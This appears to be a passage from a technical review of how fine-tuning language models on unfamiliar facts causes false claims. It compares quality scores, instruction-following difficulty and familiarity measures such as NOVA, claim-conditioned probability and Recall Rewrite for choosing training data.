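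Dang and colleagues found the same fall in attention to names after training Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented people it did not know. To test whether the fall caused the errors, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected type of fact and on real Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the names fell even further, so low attention can't be the whole cause.

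In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 20 per cent of the data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. The tested facts were not in the training data, so the final stage could not have taught them again. This suggests that the model still stored many of the facts it would otherwise have got wrong.

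To see which tasks the damage spreads to, they also trained on unknown facts in reasoning tasks, such as working out which field a person's degree subject belongs to, and wrote variants that changed the wording, the meaning or both. Performance fell by 25.6 per cent on the original tasks, by 16.6 to 18.8 per cent on variants with similar wording, and by 5.9 to 6.7 per cent on variants with different wording. The smaller figure in each range is for variants that changed the meaning, which evidently mattered much less than changing the wording. Both this study and the one by Kaplan and colleagues found more damage on questions that more closely resembled the training questions, but Kaplan and colleagues varied the names and kept the wording fixed.

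Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, reached a different conclusion about attention. They pretrained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss grew with the number of new people. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such loss.

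The attention patterns barely changed during this collapse. A simple network with no attention showed the same behaviour, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the feed-forward layers, which work rather like a look-up table for facts. Kaplan and colleagues found supporting evidence in a larger model. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, accuracy on known facts ended at 78.2 per cent, compared with 78.0 when they trained the whole model.

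The disagreement may come from the training format. Zucchet et al. fine-tuned on the same kind of biography as in pretraining, so the model had already learned where to find the name. Ghosal et al. and Dang et al. trained their models on a question format, so the models had to learn what to attend to. If so, fine-tuning on unknown facts may make a model forget some facts and fail to retrieve others.

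Zucchet and colleagues also found confident errors before any fine-tuning. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals in pretraining, it became overconfident about people it had never encountered, though it was less confident about them than about people it knew. This model therefore already tended to guess, although fine-tuning on unknown facts may strengthen that tendency.

### New answers in unrelated sentences

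Interference can also introduce a new answer where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion.

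Sun and colleagues inserted one text at a time into the ordinary training of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and measured how much likelier a keyword from that text became in unrelated sentences on the same theme. The best predictor of this increase was how surprising the keyword had been in its own text before training. The keyword tended to leak into other sentences if the model had given it a probability below about 0.001, and mostly didn't otherwise. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart, were enough to show this pattern. The leak was much weaker in sentences on other themes, such as sentences about jobs when the keyword was a colour.

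Surprise seems to cause the leak, not just predict it. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the worst texts to lead up to the keyword more gradually, the keyword became less surprising and the leak fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other models. The models still learned the original texts. Sun and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. The leak grew with memorisation in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

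For the uninformed student, "Tromsø" is a surprising word in the answer about Agnes Thorvald. Learning it might make the student more likely to name Tromsø as the birthplace of other people too. The associative-memory model allows for this, because prompts that call for the same type of answer could overlap just as similar names do. But many of the texts were fantastical, so an ordinary obscure fact could have a smaller effect.

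### What this means for choosing training data

If the main problem is a habit of guessing, the target answers are at fault. A developer should avoid training on confident answers to questions the student can't answer, regardless of the subject's name, and could replace some of them with abstentions.

If interference causes the damage, the subject matter of the new facts matters more. Training on facts about thousands of obscure towns could damage what the model knows about other towns, while training on a list of part numbers might do little harm. The developer would want to test the model on known facts that resemble the new ones, since a general exam could miss the loss. Most facts in ordinary fine-tuning data concern people, places and works with normal names, so few of them will be as harmless as random identifiers.

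If limited capacity caused the damage, the remedy would be to train on fewer new facts or use a larger model. This explanation has the least support of the three, and ordinary fine-tuning sets contain far fewer than a million facts.

The findings on attention suggest training on facts that the student already stores well. On history questions from MMLU, Ghosal and colleagues' Llama 7B scored 61.4 per cent after training on the more familiar half of the data, 58.8 after training on all of it and 55.6 after training on the less familiar half. On their other datasets, training on a random half worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, so a mixture can offset much of the harm. However, the PaLM 2 model that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned did best after training on facts it recalled only some of the time. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that the known examples should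 include the same types of question as the unknown ones, in similar wording.

The explanations disagree most clearly about a training set that asks for the manufacturer of each part number, when the student knows none of the answers. The interference explanation gives little reason to remove these examples. The guessing explanation gives more, because a student trained to name a manufacturer every time may also name one for part numbers it has never encountered. A test of the student's old knowledge would not detect this.

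## Why a quality score cannot show what the student knows

A quality score depends only on the prompt, the answer and the grader, so it cannot show which facts the student knows. Most developers who fine-tune a model already have a score for every example, but to find out what the student knows they still need the knowledge test, which takes millions of model runs.

### The missing input

Q(x, y) is the score a grader gives to target answer y for prompt x. K_s(x, y) is 1 if student s knows the facts in the answer and 0 if it does not. For the answer about Agnes Thorvald, Q is the same in both training runs, but K_s is 1 for the informed student and 0 for the uninformed one.

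No function f of the quality score Q can determine whether each student knows a fact. In the Thorvald pair, Q is the same for both students but only one knows the fact, so f(Q) would have to be both 1 and 0. A threshold is a function of Q, as is any scheme that converts scores into training weights, so neither can distinguish the two students.

A minimum error rate also follows from this argument. A rule that keeps or drops examples by score makes the same choice for both students, so it is wrong for one of them on every fact that only one knows. If those facts make up a share d of the total, the rule is wrong about at least d/2 of all the facts for at least one student. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model lacked 85 per cent of the facts and the largest lacked 23 per cent. The two models therefore differ on at least 62 per cent of the facts, so any such rule is wrong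 about at least 31 per cent for one of them.

Even a grader that detects every false statement can't show which facts the student knows. Once it has removed the false answers, all the remaining ones have the same mark for accuracy, whether or not the student knows the facts in them.

A quality score could still happen to match what a particular student knows, but to find out, the developer would have to test the student on at least a sample of the facts.

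### How scores and knowledge can correlate

A score can still hint at what the student knows. A grader may recognise common facts as correct and mark down obscure ones it can't verify, and the student is more likely to know the common ones. But a grader whose rubric rewards depth or rarity may favour details the student has never encountered.

For example, suppose the student knows 700 of 1,000 correct answers. If a cautious grader gives top marks to 60 per cent of the known answers and 40 per cent of the unknown ones, the top group has 420 known and 120 unknown answers, and the unknown share falls from 30 to 22 per cent. If another grader prefers specialist detail and reverses the two percentages, the top group has 280 known and 180 unknown answers, and the unknown share rises to 39 per cent. In both cases, the developer can only keep or drop the whole top group, because all its answers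 have the same score.

Whether higher-rated answers contain more or fewer unknown facts probably depends on the grader. Si and colleagues suspect that highly rated data contain more, because the answers often go into expert-level detail. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that the usual reward models tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. But *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers only 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 needed for AlpaGasus.

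### When better answers make a worse student

Short factual answers let researchers vary how well the student knows the facts while keeping answer quality almost constant. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted questions about locations into groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly. They trained Llama 3 8B for one epoch on 1,920 questions from one group at a time. All the target answers were reference answers of the same kind, so a quality grader would have had little reason to prefer one group.

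Accuracy on new questions was 45.5 per cent after training on facts the model never completed correctly. It was 57.5 per cent after training on facts it got right between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9 per cent after training on those it got right more than three quarters of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 40.8 per cent after training on facts it never completed correctly and 54.9 per cent after training on those it got right between a quarter and half of the time.

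In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues compared training on more and less accurate answers. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with passages supplied by a search system. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies on writing biographies of 183 other people without search.

| Model writing the test biographies | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
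|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with search | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with search | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Search made the base model's biographies much more accurate, so a grader checking facts should prefer the training set written with search. But the student trained on that set made about two more false claims per biography than the student trained on biographies written without search, and almost no additional correct ones.

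The gap of 2.2 points is small for a test on 183 people. Lin and colleagues did not check which claims Llama 2 knew, so their explanation that the search results introduced unknown facts is an inference. The texts written with search may also have differed in style.

The effect was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. When the preferred biographies came from the model with search and the rejected ones from the model without it, FActScore fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false claims per biography. When both came from the model without search and were ranked by FActScore, the trained model scored 41.6. Ranking answers by accuracy therefore helped when the student could produce those answers itself.

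Lin and colleagues also trained Llama 2 70B on the best-ranked human answers to 3,200 OASST1 prompts. This model's FActScore on biographies was 44.7, compared with 48.5 for a second model trained on the base model's own answers. The second model also did better on factual questions from AlpacaEval (42.0 against 38.6), but slightly worse on a third set (53.3 against 54.4). A judge preferred its answers to the first model's 48.1 per cent of the time, so the human answers were a little better for teaching helpfulness.

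### Helpfulness and truthfulness

Wu and colleagues studied this trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, training for three epochs. Their main training set was LFRQA, which contains long, human-written answers full of specialist facts that a model would normally need to look up. They varied how much of LFRQA they used and whether they added LIMA, the small set of hand-picked examples. In the table, truthfulness is the percentage of claims that are true. Helpfulness is the win rate against a model trained only on LIMA, as decided by a judge told to ignore correctness, with ties counting as half a win.

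| Training data | Biographies: truthfulness | Biographies: helpfulness | WildHalu: truthfulness | WildHalu: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of LFRQA | 56.5 | 22.1 | 82.2 | 29.7 |
| All of LFRQA | 50.2 | 15.6 | 73.8 | 22.0 |
| 10% of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 51.0 | 34.7 | 79.4 | 32.8 |
| All of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 46.8 | 26.3 | 73.0 | 28.4 |
| LIMA only | 44.4 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 50.0 |

Fine-tuning on all of LFRQA instead of a tenth of it lowered truthfulness by 6.4 points on biographies and 8.4 on WildHalu. More training, rather than unknown facts, could have caused the drop. To check, Wu and colleagues removed the quarter of claims that the student was least certain of and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers without them. With these edited answers, more data made the student more truthful.

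Helpfulness also fell as the amount of LFRQA rose, so specialist detail alone did not make the student more helpful. The other two changes showed the trade-off, since adding LIMA raised helpfulness and lowered truthfulness, while removing the uncertain claims did the reverse.

Removing uncertain claims had a p-value of about 0.000015, or 1 in 65,536, for both truthfulness and helpfulness. A one-sided test of this kind gives that value when all 16 comparisons go the same way. The direction of the effect is therefore consistent, but the compared models share much of their training data, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 16 separate experiments.

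It is less clear that unknown facts explain LIMA's effect. Only 171 of its examples are requests for information under a strict definition. LIMA might lower truthfulness mainly by teaching the student to write longer answers, which contain more claims about each subject. The student trained only on LIMA was also more truthful on WildHalu than the one trained on all of LFRQA, so the more helpful model is not always less truthful.

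### Filtering by quality or by familiarity

Si and colleagues compared filtering examples by quality, by familiarity, and by an average of the two rankings. Familiarity reflects how consistent the student's own answers are and how many of them agree with the target. The student was Llama 3 8B, and each filter kept 5 per cent of the examples in a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4.

| Filter | FActScore on biographies | MT-Bench (out of 100) |
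|---|---|---|
| None (all the data) | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Quality and familiarity | 50.5 | 64.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the three filtered sets, because they are the same size. Choosing by familiarity instead of quality raised FActScore by 11.9 points. The quality scores came from a competent grader, which picked the better answer in 92 per cent of 100 test pairs, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

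However, choosing training data by familiarity alone worked badly, scoring 16.6 points lower on MT-Bench than choosing by quality alone. In the original Alpaca data, the example ranked most familiar was a request for the opposite of "assured", with the one-word answer "Doubtful", and the one ranked least familiar was a request for five songs for a summer party. A set full of one-word answers gives the student little practice in writing useful replies. It may also contain fewer facts, so some of the gain in FActScore could come from simpler tasks rather than from better-known facts.

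Filtering by both quality and familiarity kept 8.6 of the 13.7 FActScore points that filtering by familiarity alone had gained over unfiltered data, with no loss on MT-Bench. For Llama 3 70B, the combined filter raised FActScore from 53.7 to 60.9 and MT-Bench from 73.2 to 74.3. Quality and familiarity evidently measure different things, and a developer needs to filter for both.

### Instruction-following difficulty

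Some scores do use the student. A common one is instruction-following difficulty, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced to select training data. It compares the student's loss on the answer with and without the prompt:

IFD(x, y) = L(y | x) / L(y)

Here L is the average loss per token. A score near 0 means that the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict, and a score near 1 means that it hardly helps. Li and colleagues discard examples that score above 1, where the prompt makes the answer harder to predict and probably doesn't match it. They keep the examples with the highest remaining scores. In the original method, they first train the student briefly on about 1,000 examples so that it can follow instructions before they score the data.

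Dividing by L(y) adjusts for texts that are hard to predict whatever the prompt is. The stated justification is that a modern model has learned most of its knowledge in pretraining and only needs to learn to follow instructions. That assumption fails for answers that contain facts the model does not know.

Later work often uses perplexity, the exponential of the loss, in place of the loss itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, define the score this way, as does *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026):

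IFD(x, y) = exp( L(y | x) ) / exp( L(y) ) = exp( L(y | x) − L(y) )

The two versions treat missing knowledge differently. Suppose the Thorvald answer has 30 tokens. The name has a total loss of 15 without the prompt and 1 with it, because the prompt contains the name. The facts have a total loss of 2 for the informed student and 20 for the uninformed one. The prompt does not change these losses, because the answer has already given the name. The remaining words have a total loss of 9.

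| Student | Average loss with prompt | Average loss without prompt | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Uninformed | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The ratio of perplexities is the same for both students, even though it is calculated from each student's own probabilities. The ratio of losses is higher for the student that doesn't know the facts. Since developers keep the examples with the highest difficulty, the original version, which uses the ratio of losses, would be more likely to select this answer for that student.

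A high score need not involve facts. Li and colleagues found that the most common instructions in the hardest 5 per cent of Alpaca were to write or generate a story, generate a list and explain a concept. In the easiest 5 per cent, the most common were to rewrite or edit a sentence. A request for a story determines almost none of the story's words, so it helps little in predicting one particular story. A prompt that includes the sentence to be edited already contains most of the answer.

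If difficulty mainly measured what a model doesn't know, models with very different knowledge should disagree about it. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with GPT-2, a much older model with only 124 million parameters. The rank correlation between the models' difficulty scores was 0.68 to 0.80 on three datasets, and the researchers concluded that the hard examples were probably "generally" difficult for any model. This evidence is only suggestive, because an obscure fact could be hard for both models. The two models also shared only 24 to 42 per cent of the examples in their hardest 5 per cent, so the choice of model still affects which examples a developer keeps.

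### Combining a reward with the student's loss

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, used the student's loss in the opposite direction, as a penalty. They wanted to predict which of 20 models would write the best training answers for a given student. Their score for a set of answers is

r / (1 + βL)

where r is the average reward from a reward model, L is the student's average loss on the answers, and β, which they set to 3, controls the size of the penalty. With a reward of 10, a set has a score of 4.0 if the loss is 0.5, but 2.5 if the loss is 1. The formula needs positive rewards, since a higher loss would improve a negative score.

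Unlike a plain reward, this score would favour the Thorvald answer for the informed student. But unusual phrasing also raises the loss, so a low score doesn't prove that the student lacks the knowledge.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on answers from the 20 writers and ranked the resulting students by how judges rated their replies. Three reward models, each used alone, had average rank correlations of 0.57, 0.80 and 0.87 with this ranking. Adding the student's loss to the best one raised the correlation only to 0.89. A good reward model was therefore almost enough to predict which data would produce a model that judges like. These tests did not measure factual accuracy, where the student's knowledge should matter more.

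### Why selecting difficult examples reduced false claims

Si and colleagues found that selecting for difficulty helped factual accuracy, which is unexpected if difficulty does not measure ignorance and may even favour unknown facts. They trained Llama 3 8B on different shares of Alpaca and measured FActScore on biographies. The model trained on all the data scored 42.4.

| Selection method | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
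|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following difficulty | 48.1 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Quality and diversity (a method called CaR) | 47.9 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| Quality and familiarity | 50.3 | 46.8 | 45.9 |

With 5 per cent of the data, selecting examples by difficulty gained 5.7 points, compared with 7.9 for the method designed to avoid unfamiliar facts. CaR did almost as well without measuring what the student knows. Refusals don't explain the gains, because every model answered every prompt. The model trained on difficult examples also made more claims per biography than the one trained on all the data (21.0 against 17.1), so its gain did not come from saying less.

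The amount of training may be part of the explanation. Over the same number of epochs, a model trained on 5 per cent of the data gets about a twentieth of the updates, so it has less opportunity to learn unknown facts. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 240 examples, whichever group of facts they used. With facts the model never got right, accuracy was 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240. In Si and colleagues' results, the gain from difficulty disappears as the selection grows to 15 per cent, as one would expect if much of that gain came from the small size of the set.

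The content of the selected examples may also matter. A set with many stories contains fewer real people and places, so it has fewer obscure facts for the student to copy.

Size can't fully explain the gains, because selections of the same size gave different results. On the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, fine-tuning on the top 5 per cent gave a FActScore of 43.7 when examples were chosen by quality, 46.7 by difficulty and 55.6 by familiarity. A random 5 per cent would show how much of each gain comes from size alone, but Si and colleagues' tables don't include one.

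These results are consistent with the argument about missing inputs, which concerns identifying unknown facts. Using a quality or difficulty score to select a small training set can reduce false claims, but it doesn't show that the student knows the facts in that set.

### Benchmarks that did not fall

Wu and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues for the contrary finding that training for helpfulness leaves factual knowledge intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on several small datasets and tested it on four benchmarks of reasoning, general knowledge and truthfulness. The base model averaged 53.1 per cent, the version trained on LIMA averaged 55.9, and the version trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers averaged 56.4. GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten those Alpaca answers to improve style and detail.

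All the models started with the same knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of that knowledge. They suggest that long, detailed answers teach a model to follow the meaning of a task more closely.

This is good evidence that training on 1,000 helpful examples need not damage a model's general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about guessing, because these benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions. A model choosing between four supplied answers can't invent a birthplace, as it could when writing a biography. An average can also rise while the score on one test falls. When Li and colleagues trained the original LLaMA 7B on the hardest 5 per cent of Alpaca, it averaged 52.1 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for the model trained on all of Alpaca. On MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge, it scored 36.5, compared with 41.7 for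 the other model.

Both findings about LIMA could therefore be correct. Fine-tuning on LIMA may help a model choose between given answers while making the biographies it writes less accurate, so a developer whose users will ask for long answers needs to check the claims in such answers.

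## Testing the claims in a long answer

SliCK can test whether a model knows Agnes Thorvald's birthplace, because that question has one short reference answer, but it can't test the whole answer about her. Even the informed student would almost never write the target word for word, so an exact match would fail in all 170 runs. The target also contains at least seven facts, and a student might know four of them but not the rest.

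Most real training answers contain many claims. In OASST1, Becker and colleagues found an average of 18.5 claims per answer, of which 11.5 needed stored knowledge. Wu and colleagues found 44 per answer in LIMA and about 9 in LFRQA. Discarding every answer with an unknown claim would waste much of the data. For Qwen 3 4B, only a third of the OASST1 answers would remain.

### Comparing whole answers

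Si and colleagues call their method NOVA. To measure how familiar a student is with an example, they have it write ten answers to the prompt at a temperature of 0.7. They then measure how much the answers vary and how many mean the same as the target.

To measure the variation, they represent each answer by a vector, the network's last-layer activations at the answer's final token. They treat the ten vectors as draws from a multivariate normal distribution and calculate its differential entropy:

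½ log( (2πe)^d × det Σ )

Here d is the number of dimensions, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and det Σ is its determinant, the product of its eigenvalues. A student that knows the subject should give similar answers, which would make the entropy low.

The formula fails with only ten answers. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, but ten vectors can vary around their mean in at most nine directions. At least 4,087 eigenvalues are therefore zero, so the determinant is zero and the entropy is minus infinity for every prompt. The same happens whenever there are d or fewer answers.

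For example, if two answers have the vectors (0, 0) and (2, 0), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. If the second vector is (20, 0) instead, the answers are ten times further apart and the eigenvalues are 200 and 0. The determinant is zero in both cases, so the entropy can't be used to tell them apart.

*INSIDE* (2024), a paper that Si and colleagues cite, avoids the problem by adding a small constant α to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, sets α to 0.001 and averages the base-10 logarithms of the resulting singular values. In the example above, this gives −1.35 for the closer pair and −0.35 for the other, so the closer pair correctly gets the lower score.

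Si and colleagues mention no such correction. But their simplified formula uses the sum of the eigenvalues where it should use the sum of their logarithms. The sum of the eigenvalues is the total variance, a reasonable measure of spread that works with any number of answers. They also state that the score approaches a constant when the answers agree, which is true of the total variance but not of the entropy. Their software may therefore calculate the variance, though this isn't clear from the paper. The score seems to be useful in either case, since leaving it out lowered FActScore from 50.5 to 47.6.

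High variation among a model's answers doesn't always mean that it lacks knowledge. When Si and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca by familiarity and quality together, the lowest-ranked was a question about how to impress a customer. A model can answer that in many good ways without knowing any obscure facts.

### Why two long answers rarely match

NOVA uses an entailment model, a small network that predicts whether one text implies another, to measure how many of the ten answers agree with the target. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. NOVA groups equivalent answers into clusters, assigns the target to the cluster with the highest proportion of answers that match it, and divides the size of that cluster by ten. If six answers are in the target's cluster, the share is 0.6. The familiarity score is this share divided by the measure of spread.

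The two-way test comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which used it on answers to short questions. In a manual check of 300 answers, the test was right 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, another question-answering set.

Two long answers rarely match, because each must contain everything in the other. If each fact in one answer has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the other, independently of the rest, two answers with one fact each match 81 per cent of the time, but two answers with ten facts each match only 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct answers about mammals that do not match because only one adds "like humans and dogs".

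A better judge wouldn't solve this, because the answers really differ. When Si and colleagues replaced their entailment model with GPT-4o, the final FActScore hardly changed (50.2 instead of 50.3).

For long targets, the share of matching answers is therefore likely to be near zero whether or not the student knows the facts. When no answer matches, every cluster has a proportion of zero, and the printed rule doesn't specify what to do. One-word targets such as "Doubtful" are much easier to match, which may partly explain why one ranked highest for familiarity.

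Even a perfectly accurate score for the whole answer would have limited use for a biography. If the student knows that Thorvald was a Norwegian botanist but not when she was born, the developer can't tell from a single score which part to remove.

### Scoring claims from token probabilities

Wu and colleagues score each claim separately, using claim-conditioned probability. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) introduced this measure to separate doubt about a fact from other reasons a token might be unlikely. After "Agnes Thorvald was", a model may be unsure whether to mention her birthplace or her job next, and whether to write "botanist" or "plant scientist". Neither kind of doubt makes a false statement more likely, whereas doubt about which town to name as her birthplace does.

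The procedure takes the target answer and the student's token probabilities, and has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and links each claim to its tokens in the answer.
2. For each of these tokens, the student supplies its most likely alternatives, given the prompt and the answer so far.
3. An entailment model compares the text ending in each alternative with the text ending in the original token. It labels the alternative as entailing, contradicting or neutral.
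4. The token's score is the total probability of the entailing alternatives, divided by the total probability of the entailing and contradicting ones. Neutral alternatives drop out.

The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its token scores:

uncertainty = 1 − s_1 × s_2 × … × s_m

Suppose that after "Born in", the informed student gives "Tromsø" a probability of 0.6, other towns 0.1 in total, and neutral continuations such as "a" the rest. The token's score is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If every other token in the claim has a score of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.14. The uninformed student gives 20 towns 0.05 each. If the procedure includes ten of them, one of which is Tromsø, the score is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10, and the uncertainty is 0.90.

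This method needs only one pass of the student over the target answer, but the result depends on how the answer words the claim. A claim with three tokens that each score 0.98 has an uncertainty of 0.06, while a wordier version with ten such tokens has 0.18. The entailment model also has to judge unfinished sentences, and sometimes unfinished words, because a name like Tromsø may take several tokens.

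The order of the sentences can also affect the result. If the answer mentioned the mosses of Svalbard before the birthplace, a student with no training data about Thorvald might favour a northern town and appear to have learned more than it has. This matters less when choosing training data than it would elsewhere, because the training loss depends on the same preceding text. But a user who asks only where Thorvald was born provides none of that context.

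Claim-conditioned probability is also a weak guide to whether a model's own statements are true. Wu and colleagues applied it to claims made by their fine-tuned models and searched for the cut-off that best separated true claims from false ones. The highest balanced accuracy they found in any setting was about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This gives some reason to doubt the method's labels for training claims, although it doesn't measure their accuracy, because whether a claim is true is a different question from whether the model knows it.

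### A cut-off that always removes a quarter

Wu and colleagues label a claim uncertain if its score is above the 75th percentile for all claims in the dataset. Apart from ties, this marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain for every student.

If a student knows 95 of 100 claims and the cut-off marks 25 as uncertain, at least 20 of those 25 are facts the student knows. If a student knows only 40 of the 100, the cut-off still marks 25 as uncertain, so at least 35 of the 75 claims it labels as certain are facts the student doesn't know. Even a perfect ranking would produce these errors.

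The same percentile can also correspond to very different scores in two datasets. At the 75th percentile, the product of a claim's token scores was about 0.037 in LIMA and 0.0025 in LFRQA. (The published values are negative, and seem to be the product with a minus sign in front.) A claim with a product of 0.01 would count as uncertain in LIMA but certain in LFRQA, even though the student's probabilities are the same. "Certain" means only that a claim isn't among the most doubtful quarter.

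A fixed threshold would let the share of uncertain claims vary between students, but someone would have to choose the threshold. Wu and colleagues considered tuning it on examples from the test domain, but decided against it because they wanted to measure how well the training carried over to new domains.

### Asking the student about each claim

Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, tests claims with questions. The student model answers the questions, and GPT-5-mini does everything else.

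GPT-5-mini first lists what someone would have to be taught to produce an equivalent answer. It separates claims that need stored knowledge from those that don't, such as opinions and inferences, which always count as known. For each claim that needs stored knowledge, it then writes five questions, which must make sense on their own and not give away the answer. The student sees five examples of the format, then answers each question twice at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5-mini labels each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it, or unrelated to it.

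The default rule, written 2/1/2/1, classifies a claim as known if it meets two conditions:

- At least 2 questions have at least 1 entailing answer.
- At most 2 questions have at least 1 contradicting answer.

The test requires two entailing questions in case one leaks the answer. It tolerates two contradicting ones because a vague question can have several right answers.

The table shows the uninformed student's results on two claims. These results are invented. One claim, that Tromsø is a city in Norway, is background knowledge for the answer about Thorvald. The other is about where she was born.

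| Question | Tromsø is a city in Norway | Agnes Thorvald was born in Tromsø |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | entails, entails | contradicts, contradicts |
| 2 | entails, entails | contradicts, entails |
| 3 | entails, unrelated | contradicts, contradicts |
| 4 | unrelated, unrelated | contradicts, contradicts |
| 5 | entails, contradicts | contradicts, unrelated |
| Entailing questions (at least 2 needed) | 4 | 1 |
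| Contradicting questions (at most 2 allowed) | 1 | 5 |
| Result | known, kept | unknown, removed |

The student named Tromsø once by luck, which would have been enough for SliCK. Under the 2/1/2/1 rule, a student guessing evenly and independently among 20 towns would almost never pass, because its wrong guesses count against it. If the rule ignored contradictions, that student would pass about 8 per cent of the time. With only two possible answers, a guessing student would pass about 10 per cent of the time even under the full rule. A student that always makes the same guess will pass whenever that guess is right.

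Across OASST1, 31,654 of the 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims passed for Qwen 3 4B, or 79.4 per cent. That figure describes the rule as much as the model:

| Rule | Change from the default | Claims classified as known |
|---|---|---|
| 2/1/2/1 | none | 79.4% |
| 1/1/2/1 | one entailing question is enough | 83.2% |
| 2/1/5/3 | contradictions don't matter | 84.7% |
| 2/1/0/1 | no contradictions allowed | 62.3% |
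| 3/2/2/1 | three questions must have two entailing answers each | 53.6% |

### How the questions go wrong

At its best, the test finds a specific gap in what the student, Qwen, knows. One OASST1 answer correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. All ten times, Qwen answered 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the test removed the claim.

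Other claims are removed because their questions test the wrong fact. One claim stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. A separate claim already covered Warsaw's status as the capital, so only the year was new. Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but all five questions also asked for the city. Qwen named the wrong city in response to three of them, which was too many for the claim to pass. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions named Kraków.

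Strict marking also causes errors. For one claim about a "large language model", GPT-5-mini marked eight answers as unrelated because they said only "language model" or named natural language processing. Of the 8,199 claims that failed, 1,575 (19 per cent) had no contradicting answer, and the student may have known many of these. The 392 failed claims with at least six entailing answers out of ten are another sign of error.

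The test can also pass false claims because it compares the student's answers with the target rather than with outside evidence. A popular myth passes if it appears in both, so developers still need to check the facts in the target answers.

Gekhman and colleagues checked SliCK by testing a fine-tuned model on the questions labelled Unknown. None of the three methods has been checked this way. The evidence for their labels is mainly worked examples and the performance of models trained on the filtered data.

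### Haiku, reasoning and code

Some answers depend on knowledge they never state. A haiku about autumn may contain no factual claim, but a student must know the three-line form and the syllable counts to write one. Claim-conditioned probability scores only what is in the text, and Wu and colleagues apply it only to requests for information. Recall Rewrite can cover the haiku because GPT-5-mini lists the knowledge behind an answer, including its format. However, correctly answering "How many lines does a haiku have?" doesn't prove that the student can write one, and it might write good haiku without being able to explain the rules.

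Multi-step reasoning raises a similar problem. Someone who knows every fact in a proof may be unable to put them together. Recall Rewrite doesn't test this ability, because it treats general reasoning as needing no stored knowledge. A fact the student doesn't know can also go untested if it is labeled as reasoning. If the Thorvald answer added that she lived to about 73, GPT-5-mini might label the age as an inference from her birth and death dates and keep it even when the student knows neither date. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that good questions are harder to write for answers that combine many facts, steps and unstated assumptions.

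The reverse can happen too. The student is prompted for a single full sentence, which may keep a model from working out an answer it could reach in several steps.

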